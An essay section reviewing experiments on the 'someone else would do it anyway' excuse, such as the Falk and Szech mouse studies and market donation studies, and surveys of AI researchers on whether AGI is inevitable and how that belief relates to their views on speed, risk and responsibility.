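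A working paper version, Falk and Szech (2017), gives results for 252 people, mostly students in Bonn. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group lost all its mice. The difference in agreement is 12.6 percentage points, but the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 25 points.

Under the group rule, a refusal saves the mice only if the other seven people also refuse. If a participant cares about consequences and eight deaths trouble them eight times as much as one, taking the money is easier in the group than alone whenever the chance that all seven others refuse is below one in eight, or 12.5%. Half the participants in groups put that chance at 10% or less.

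Participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive were less likely to agree to the killing. Those whose estimate of *p* was ten percentage points higher were 8.4 points less likely to agree. Of the seventeen people who guessed that nobody else in their group had agreed, only one took the money. But about 18% of those who put *p* at zero still refused. They gave up €10 without expecting to save anything, much as Rotblat left Los Alamos knowing that the project would continue.

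### The same choice with a charity

Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a donation. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, the whole €120 donation was cancelled if even one person kept the money. In some groups, members decided one after another, and each learned what the earlier ones had done.

| Selfish choice | Alone | In a group, all at once | In a group, in turn |
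|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to the killing for €10 | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Keep €10 instead of donating | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

This result is more convincing than the first, because the gap between deciding alone and deciding simultaneously in a group is 18.6 points and clearly different from zero. When participants unexpectedly got a second round, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 points in the groups that decided simultaneously but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

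In the groups that decided in turn, only 32% of people took the money when nobody before them had, a smaller share than among people deciding alone. After the first person took it, 95% of the rest did too. By then the donation was lost, so holding back achieved nothing. The 1939 secrecy pact similarly collapsed once Joliot refused to join.

Participants who said that others would take the money might have been making excuses for themselves. Falk and Szech tested this by paying 87 onlookers, who had no money at stake in the choice itself, to predict what participants in the charity experiment would do. The onlookers' estimates were close to those of the participants. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance that one person would be decisive, which was about 0.2%. Participants were therefore more replaceable than they thought, whereas people inventing excuses would be expected to exaggerate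 how replaceable they were.

This counts against the rationalisation explanation. But the participants knew the rules exactly and only had to guess how seven other people would choose. It is much harder to estimate whether a rival will build an AI system within five years, which makes it easier to settle on a convenient answer.

Some people also seem to like being uncertain about the harm they cause. In an earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech (2016) let each participant choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them the same percentage of €20. More than 30% chose a probability between 0 and 100%. Falk and Szech interpret this as a way to take some money and still think fairly well of oneself. It could also be an ordinary compromise, since a lower probability gave the mouse a better chance of surviving.

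### Do social norms stop the excuse?

Most scientists work in fields with norms about what is acceptable, and these norms might limit how far they use the replacement excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people did not use the excuse where the selfish act was considered immoral under a social norm. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

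The caution was wise, because people in a larger experiment broke a norm that they themselves recognised. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which five buyers and five sellers traded for profit. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth more than €1.50 to the traders, but profits then shrank until the buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share.

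The three main markets had 100 participants each and differed in how much one person could trade. In two of them, a trader who held back reduced the total the market could reach. In the third, any one trader could make all the trades, so others could make up for anyone who held back.

| Most that one person could trade | Trades made, as a share of the maximum | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
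|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 units | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 of 15 units | 78.3% | 32% |
| All 15 units | 99% | 83% |

Only 9% of the participants in the unrestricted market were willing to cancel a donation in a private decision, even when the experimenters offered each of them the full €0.20 instead of a share of it.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants what other people would consider appropriate, and paid them for matching the most common answer. Across all the experiments, 841 of 1,022 people rated taking €1 instead of making the donation as socially inappropriate. They judged it a little less harshly in a market than in a private decision, but ratings did not differ significantly between the three markets. Participants in the unrestricted market knew the norm as well as the others did but did not follow it.

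The two sets of results may be compatible. On average, participants in the markets rated cancelling a donation as no more than "somewhat" inappropriate, and a stronger norm might have held them back. Virologists who disagree about whether an experiment is acceptable also lack a strong norm. A field can more easily resist the excuse when it already condemns the work, as biologists now condemn making mirror bacteria.

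### Careful people in a market

A few unscrupulous traders could have made nearly all the trades in the unrestricted market. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people whose concern for the donation was close to average, and told them how the groups had been chosen. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. Each trader could expect the others to trade, and this was enough to lead them to trade too.

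This result gives reason to doubt that adding careful competitors would make a race safe. AI companies differ from these traders in many ways. For example, a careful company can build a safer product, but a careful trader could not make a trade less harmful. Even so, companies with fairly good intentions may do things in competition that none of them would do alone.

In the most direct test of whether beliefs affect behavior, the experimenters changed what traders expected. They told some traders about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to trade a particular unit, and others about a session in which nobody had. When traders first reached that unit, those who had heard about the busy session expected 3.7 more people to be active than the others did. Of the traders who moved first, 70% were active after hearing about the busy session, compared with 44% after hearing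 about the quiet one.

The experimenters assigned the information at random, so it must have caused the difference, but it could have done so in two ways. Hearing that nobody traded suggests to people that they are less replaceable, and also that decent people hold back. Similarly, news that a rival laboratory has gone ahead with a risky experiment makes abstaining seem less useful and going ahead seem more normal.

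### When only the words change

The mouse and market experiments varied how replaceable participants actually were. A German survey experiment is closer to the situation of scientists and executives, who often hear only a claim that someone else will do the work. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people to choose between cheaper products and more expensive ones with lower carbon emissions, for example between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train. The purchases were hypothetical, but for one in five participants the researchers gave one choice real consequences, either paying the participant the price difference or funding an equivalent cut in emissions.

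Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they did not. Others read that the seat might stay empty and go to waste. A third group read only background facts, including that the flight would definitely take place, and a control group received neither facts nor excuses.

Both excuses led to more selfish choices, and the one about waste had the larger effect. Holzmann's later dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), reports the same pattern. The excuse about waste implies that no one else will take the seat, so people do not need to believe in a replacement to be swayed, and hearing that the harm will happen whatever they choose may be enough.

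The excuses also made participants think that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable. Danzer and Holzmann found that people who had read an excuse needed a smaller discount to switch to the high-emission product than those who had not. Hearing the excuse repeatedly could therefore weaken the norms that might otherwise restrain it.

### How observers judge a replaceable person

An excuse is more tempting if other people accept it. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) examines how observers assign responsibility to someone who could easily have been replaced. In the first experiment, 50 people read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor built a ship together. Each worker had between zero and three possible replacements. Participants rated each worker's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100.

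The more replacements workers had, the less responsible observers considered them, although all three workers had done their part. Wu and Gerstenberg explain the ratings by the chance that at least one replacement would have been available. If each of *n* replacements is available with probability *q*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In their fitted model, responsibility falls by about 28 points as this chance goes from zero to one. If *q* were one half, the first replacement would lower the rating by about 14 points, the second by about 7 and the third by about 3.5.

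Even someone who would certainly have been replaced would therefore still get a rating of about 60. Observers hold replaceable people less responsible but don't excuse them entirely. Not everyone makes this reduction, since the ratings of 18 of the 50 participants better fit a model in which every contributor is equally responsible.

These ratings were for a ship that the village wanted, so they measure credit more than blame. Another 50 people showed the same pattern when rating gears in a machine, which suggests that people were judging causes rather than morals. They may be less forgiving when the outcome is a death. But if the discount also applies to harm, a scientist who says that others would have done the work can expect at least some sympathy.

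### Warming to what seems certain

Believing that a technology is coming might also weaken safeguards by making people like it more. Psychologists call this rationalisation too, but here the belief comes before the favourable attitude. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost varied how likely a victory by George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed. Their study, published in 2002, found that supporters of both parties rated a victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed the candidate.

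Kristin Laurin found a similar shift outside the laboratory in three studies published in 2018. People's attitudes were more favourable in the days just after an expected change took effect than in the days just before. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency.

If this applies to AI, people who are told it is inevitable may come to see it as less dangerous and less in need of control. But two of the three changes Laurin studied were restrictions, and people came to view those more favourably too. Rationalisation could therefore also build support for a safeguard, once a government has clearly decided to impose it. Her results also suggest that people's views shift further once an expected change takes effect, so a forecast may have less effect than a law or product that already exists.

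### The option that participants did not have

None of these experiments measured support for regulating AI among people who had been told it was inevitable. The closest substitute is another experiment in Holzmann's dissertation, about a price on carbon emissions. Participants made purchases that caused emissions, either as the only buyer in a market or alongside a second buyer who could buy in their place. They then voted on whether to introduce the carbon price.

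Having a second buyer lowered support for the carbon price by five percentage points when the money went to the general state budget, but had no such effect under the other two ways of using the money. This is some evidence for the resignation prediction, although in theory people who cannot reduce emissions by holding back have more reason to want a rule that binds everyone. The effect is also small, and one result out of three is easier to get by chance than a consistent pattern.

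Participants in the mouse, charity and market experiments could cause harm for money or abstain, but they had no option to add a safeguard. The experiments can therefore show that replaceability weakens restraint, but not whether people then put more effort into containment or defence. The data cannot distinguish someone who would have taken the €10 and spent half of it on protecting the mice from someone who did not care.

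The participants were also mostly students or members of the public, and they were deciding about small sums. A scientist may have spent years on a project and may lose a career by leaving it, and so has more reason to want an excuse. But scientists have colleagues who will remember what they did, whereas the participants in Bonn collected their money in sealed envelopes. Scientists might therefore use the excuse more or less often than the participants did.

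With a few changes, the mouse experiment could test the missing choice, whether to pay for a safeguard. Experimenters could give everyone €5 at the start and let them spend €3 on a barrier that halves the chance of the eight mice dying, no matter who agrees to the killing. They would also vary the chance that the mice are in danger even if the participant refuses. At 10%, a barrier bought by someone who refuses saves 0.4 mice on average. At 95%, it saves 3.8, so anyone who cares about the mice has much more reason to pay.

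If people bought fewer barriers as the danger became more certain, that would be evidence of resignation. If fewer refused the €10 but more paid for a barrier, that would support redirection. To test whether commitment produces the belief, the experimenters could hide the true chance and ask some participants to estimate it before they hear about the money and others after they accept it.

In the first version, each participant should be the only one able to buy the barrier. A later version could let all eight people buy it, because scientists can also leave the safeguards to someone else.

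## Surveys of AI researchers on inevitability and safety

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

The researchers who agreed were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to say they worried most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

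### What the UCL team asked

The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of them, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

The survey included one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. The team then compared the worries of people who thought AGI was inevitable with those of people who did not.

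| Main worry | Thought AGI inevitable | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

These shares are small, and the great majority of believers named something more ordinary. If the people who answered the open question split over AGI as the whole sample did, the first row compares about 95 believers with about 9 people who disagreed.

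The gaps are probably not due to chance. With 51 categories and five ways of dividing the sample, the team could have run 255 comparisons, and about 13 would pass the usual 5% test even if there were no real differences. But if belief in AGI were unrelated to worry about privacy, a gap as large as the one in the table would appear in about one in 50,000 surveys, and the other two gaps are wider.

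The limit of one answer per person also doesn't fully explain the first row. The share who chose hype was eight percentage points higher among sceptics. If that had reduced their other answers proportionally, their figure for existential risk would have fallen from 5% to about 4.6%, not to 1%.

### Wanting speed and fearing the result

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29% of the whole sample agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and four in ten disagreed. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than average to agree, and more likely to think AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Even if everyone who agreed had thought AGI was inevitable, they would have made up only 57% of that group, so at least 43% of the group did not agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

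Researchers who believed research could not be stopped favored speed, which leaves little room for restraint. This fits the prediction that resignation would lead them to neglect safeguards. Their more frequent mentions of catastrophe fit it less well. People who have given up on influencing a technology may still fear it, but they have no obvious reason to mention catastrophe more often than people who have not given up.

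Redirection, the shift from trying to stop a technology to trying to control it, has the opposite difficulty. Someone who opposes a pause as futile need not want maximum speed, and someone trying to make AGI safe before it arrives should welcome extra years, as the AI Futures Project would. The survey also asked about worry, which is a poor measure of effort.

The most likely explanation is that the believers who wanted speed and those who feared extinction were mostly different people. Around 95 believers named existential risk or alignment, while more than 600 must have wanted maximum speed, so the two groups may not have overlapped at all. Both groups took AGI seriously, whereas someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has no reason to hurry towards it or fear it. On this reading, expecting AGI leads people to hold stronger opinions about it, but what those opinions are depends on their other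 beliefs.

Some AI researchers may want the benefits of AI soon and still name extinction as the worst thing that might happen. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

The survey provides slight evidence against the idea that people come to believe in AGI because they make a living from it. Respondents who worked in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and hype was the typical worry of people who doubted AGI. If a commercial stake produced the belief, one would expect people in firms to name hype less often. But "firms" here ranges from AGI companies to businesses that use AI for routine office work, so we can't infer much about OpenAI or Anthropic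 from this result.

### What people were agreeing to

"AGI is inevitable" is a weaker claim than "nobody can stop AGI". The question mentioned no date, so a researcher could agree because the human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, and they expect somebody to build it in the next few centuries. The same researcher could still believe that a government could delay AGI by twenty years, or that careful engineering would make it safer.

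The team deliberately left AGI undefined, and people in the field use the term for anything from a competent office assistant to a machine more intelligent than humanity. Some respondents who thought AGI was inevitable and wanted it developed quickly may have had the office assistant in mind.

The comparisons also don't adjust for other ways believers and non-believers might differ. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all AI researchers work on language models, and that 70% of those researchers think AGI is inevitable, compared with 30% of the rest. Suppose 40% of language-model researchers and 18% of the others want maximum speed, regardless of their views on AGI. Then 33% of believers and 25% of non-believers would want maximum speed, even though believing AGI is inevitable has no effect on researchers' views about speed.

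The survey is more than two years old and predates the reasoning models that began to appear later in 2024. Expectations have risen since. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the spring of 2026, its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters expected AI to have more impact than it had expected nine months earlier.

Support for slowing down may have risen too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a stronger position than disagreeing with the UCL statement, because someone content with the pace of 2024 would have rejected "as quickly as possible" without wanting a slowdown. The two results therefore don't measure a change in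 opinion, although both suggest that many researchers opposed maximum speed. If belief in AGI also grew over those two years, it was not accompanied by a general push for speed across the field.

### A dispute about who answers

The UCL survey's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who runs a rival series of surveys, puts the rate at 4%, counting only the people whose answers the UCL team analysed. Her own 2023 survey got answers from 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she contacted. She offered payment, sent many reminders and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would not dominate the replies.

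O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey asks researchers to put a probability on human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In their view, this treats guesses as expertise and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), turned down his invitation to take the survey for a similar reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

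Grace answers the charge of bias fairly well. The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, and the median was the same among people who had thought very little about the social effects of very advanced AI. Those people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable.

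The two surveys also conflict less than the exchanges between the two survey teams suggest. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team wrote "Our survey suggests not", but it had asked people for the one thing that worried them most. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and finds that alarming can still name disinformation because it is already happening.

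A low response rate matters less for the link between inevitability and worry than for the 51% figure, but it could still distort that link. If enthusiastic and alarmed researchers are both more likely to respond than calm believers, belief in AGI will look more closely tied to strong opinions than it is.

### Support for safety, without the question about inevitability

Other surveys have asked researchers more directly about safety. In 2016, about half of the researchers in Grace's first survey thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2019, about two thirds of the machine learning researchers in a survey led by Baobao Zhang wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, as did about 70% of those in Grace's 2023 survey. Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

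Grace and Zhang also asked when machines would match people at most tasks. Grace told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts do not show whether they thought AI could be stopped. A researcher who believed a treaty could halt the work could still have predicted 2060.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes another survey, which 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics answered in 2022. About 57% thought AGI was on its way, 58% thought it was a concern, and 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. These figures do not show how many respondents both expected AGI and considered it a concern, but the share could have been as low as 15%.

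In a later AAAI survey of 475 people, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They could still think AGI inevitable, since somebody might find a better method. When asked to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, 77% chose the second. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing it, and the wording made it sound much more responsible than the alternative.

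Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such answers. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. The 111 who replied rated nine statements, none of them about whether AI was inevitable or could be stopped.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
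| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. Agreeing that one's profession should be concerned is evidently easy, so a figure like 77% does not measure how much safety work anyone would do.

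Field also asked how soon people wanted AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it sooner were more confident that people could control it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. This could help explain the UCL result. Researchers who regard AGI as inevitable may still disagree about whether it can be turned off, and those who think it can will want it sooner.

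The safety researchers in Field's sample were less likely than the academics or the industry staff to dismiss AGI as too far away, and more likely to think existing methods could produce it. On whether AGI is too far away, they averaged 1.86, against 3.18 for the academics. So the people working on safety tended to be those who expected AGI to arrive. However, there were only about ten of them, and most came from one fellowship programme that Field also belonged to, where they may have picked up both opinions.

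### Researchers who expect AI to do their jobs

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at a frontier company, one of the few building the most capable models, and four had left one. The rest came mainly from universities and other technology firms. The interviewers invited 182 people and found some participants through personal connections, so the group leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously.

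Seventeen of the 25 described much the same sequence, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects on its own. Nearly all were willing to discuss runaway improvement as the natural consequence, though the academics were more doubtful about it than the people at frontier companies. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The number depends on the threshold used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a chart in the survey paper as showing that 14 of the 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

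Most of these researchers therefore expected the technology and feared it, which at least shows that one person can hold both of the views in the UCL figures. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to disclose more about what they are building.

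That looks like redirection, since transparency is a form of oversight that lets the work go on. But the interviewees' doubts about red lines were partly technical. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people are worried about. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check but might have little to do with whether the process was running out of control. Someone could make this objection and still believe that governments can stop AI research.

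They also expected competition to weaken oversight. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep their best research systems for internal use, and a fifth thought they would release them. In 12 interviews, people said a release would help competitors catch up, and in ten they said companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research. Others, including a startup founder who said "Holding a model back is expensive," thought the need for revenue would force a release.

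A professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck in research, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". This forecast of what rivals and employers will do is close to the premise of *Pacing the Frontier*, and it does not imply that joint action would fail. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an account of the interviews for general readers, reports that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Those companies are meanwhile making the automation of research a priority.

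### Who they think is responsible

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, more than O'Donovan and colleagues had expected. People who excuse their work by saying someone else would do it anyway are usually asking to be held less responsible for it.

Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which are problems with how people use AI. Far fewer people worried about the motives of the companies building it. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, describes "a sense of technological inevitability" in the field and adds that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Researchers thought the public could help decide what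 to do with AI once it existed, but should have less say in what they built.

The published results give the share of researchers who accepted responsibility and the share who thought AGI inevitable, but do not compare the two groups. They therefore do not test whether researchers who think the technology is coming anyway are more likely to leave responsibility to those downstream. Since both shares are majorities, at least some researchers must have accepted responsibility and also thought AGI inevitable.

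David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023. The engineers built systems from software that many other people had written, then passed those systems on to others. When Widder and Nafus went through guidelines for responsible AI with them, the engineers often thought the questions fell outside their power or their responsibility. Any of them could have sincerely agreed with the UCL statement while taking "the people who create AI systems" to mean the person at the next stage.

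### From worry to action

The UCL survey covered belief in inevitability but not what researchers had done about their worries. The 2009 survey of life scientists had questions about conduct but none about inevitability. None of the surveys or interview studies described here compares the conduct of AI developers who think the technology is inevitable with that of developers who do not, so they cannot show whether believers refuse work, raise objections or change jobs more or less often than their colleagues.

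The closest thing to such evidence is a small interview study that Widder and colleagues published in 2022. They interviewed members of an open-source project that makes software for creating deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Beliefs that technology is neutral and inevitable were central to how the members described their responsibilities and the actions they thought were open to them. The members paid considerable attention to faults in the code, but thought they could do much less about people who misused it.

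This is consistent with resignation, at least towards misuse, but Widder and colleagues interviewed only people who had already joined the project, so the study has no comparison group. It left out anyone who believed that deepfakes were inevitable but stayed away or went to work on detecting them. The members may also have found the belief convenient after they joined. Open-source developers also have unusually good reason to believe it, because anyone can copy the code and continue if they stop.

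Another study by Widder and colleagues, published in 2023, suggests that belief may affect conduct less than circumstances do. They surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Engineers' insecure positions or their organisations' incentives often limited their attempts to address these concerns. An engineer whose right to stay in a country depends on a job has a strong reason to keep quiet, whatever they think about the future of AI. If such engineers also tell themselves that the work would happen anyway, someone reading a survey of them might wrongly attribute their silence to that belief.

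Most researchers at frontier companies are well paid, so they can more easily afford to leave, but leaving may mean giving up a fortune in shares. Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left, such as Jacob Coxon. If those who worry most tend to resign, the remaining staff who believe research cannot be stopped will look less concerned than believers in general, even if the belief itself has no effect on how concerned people are.

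*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests a way to separate some of these motives. It notes that many researchers continue their work despite concerns about the race. It asks whether they might take on personal risk by pledging to stop work under certain conditions, such as enough colleagues making the same pledge.

Such a pledge would remove the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Researchers who carry on only for that reason should be willing to sign, since the pledge would bind them only once many of their possible replacements had stopped too. Those who carry on for the money, or because the work is interesting, would still have a reason to refuse. Before asking for signatures, the organisers could ask each researcher whether AI is inevitable, and whether it would still be inevitable if most of their colleagues stopped,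 then see which answer predicted signing. They would learn who would really stop only after enough people had signed.
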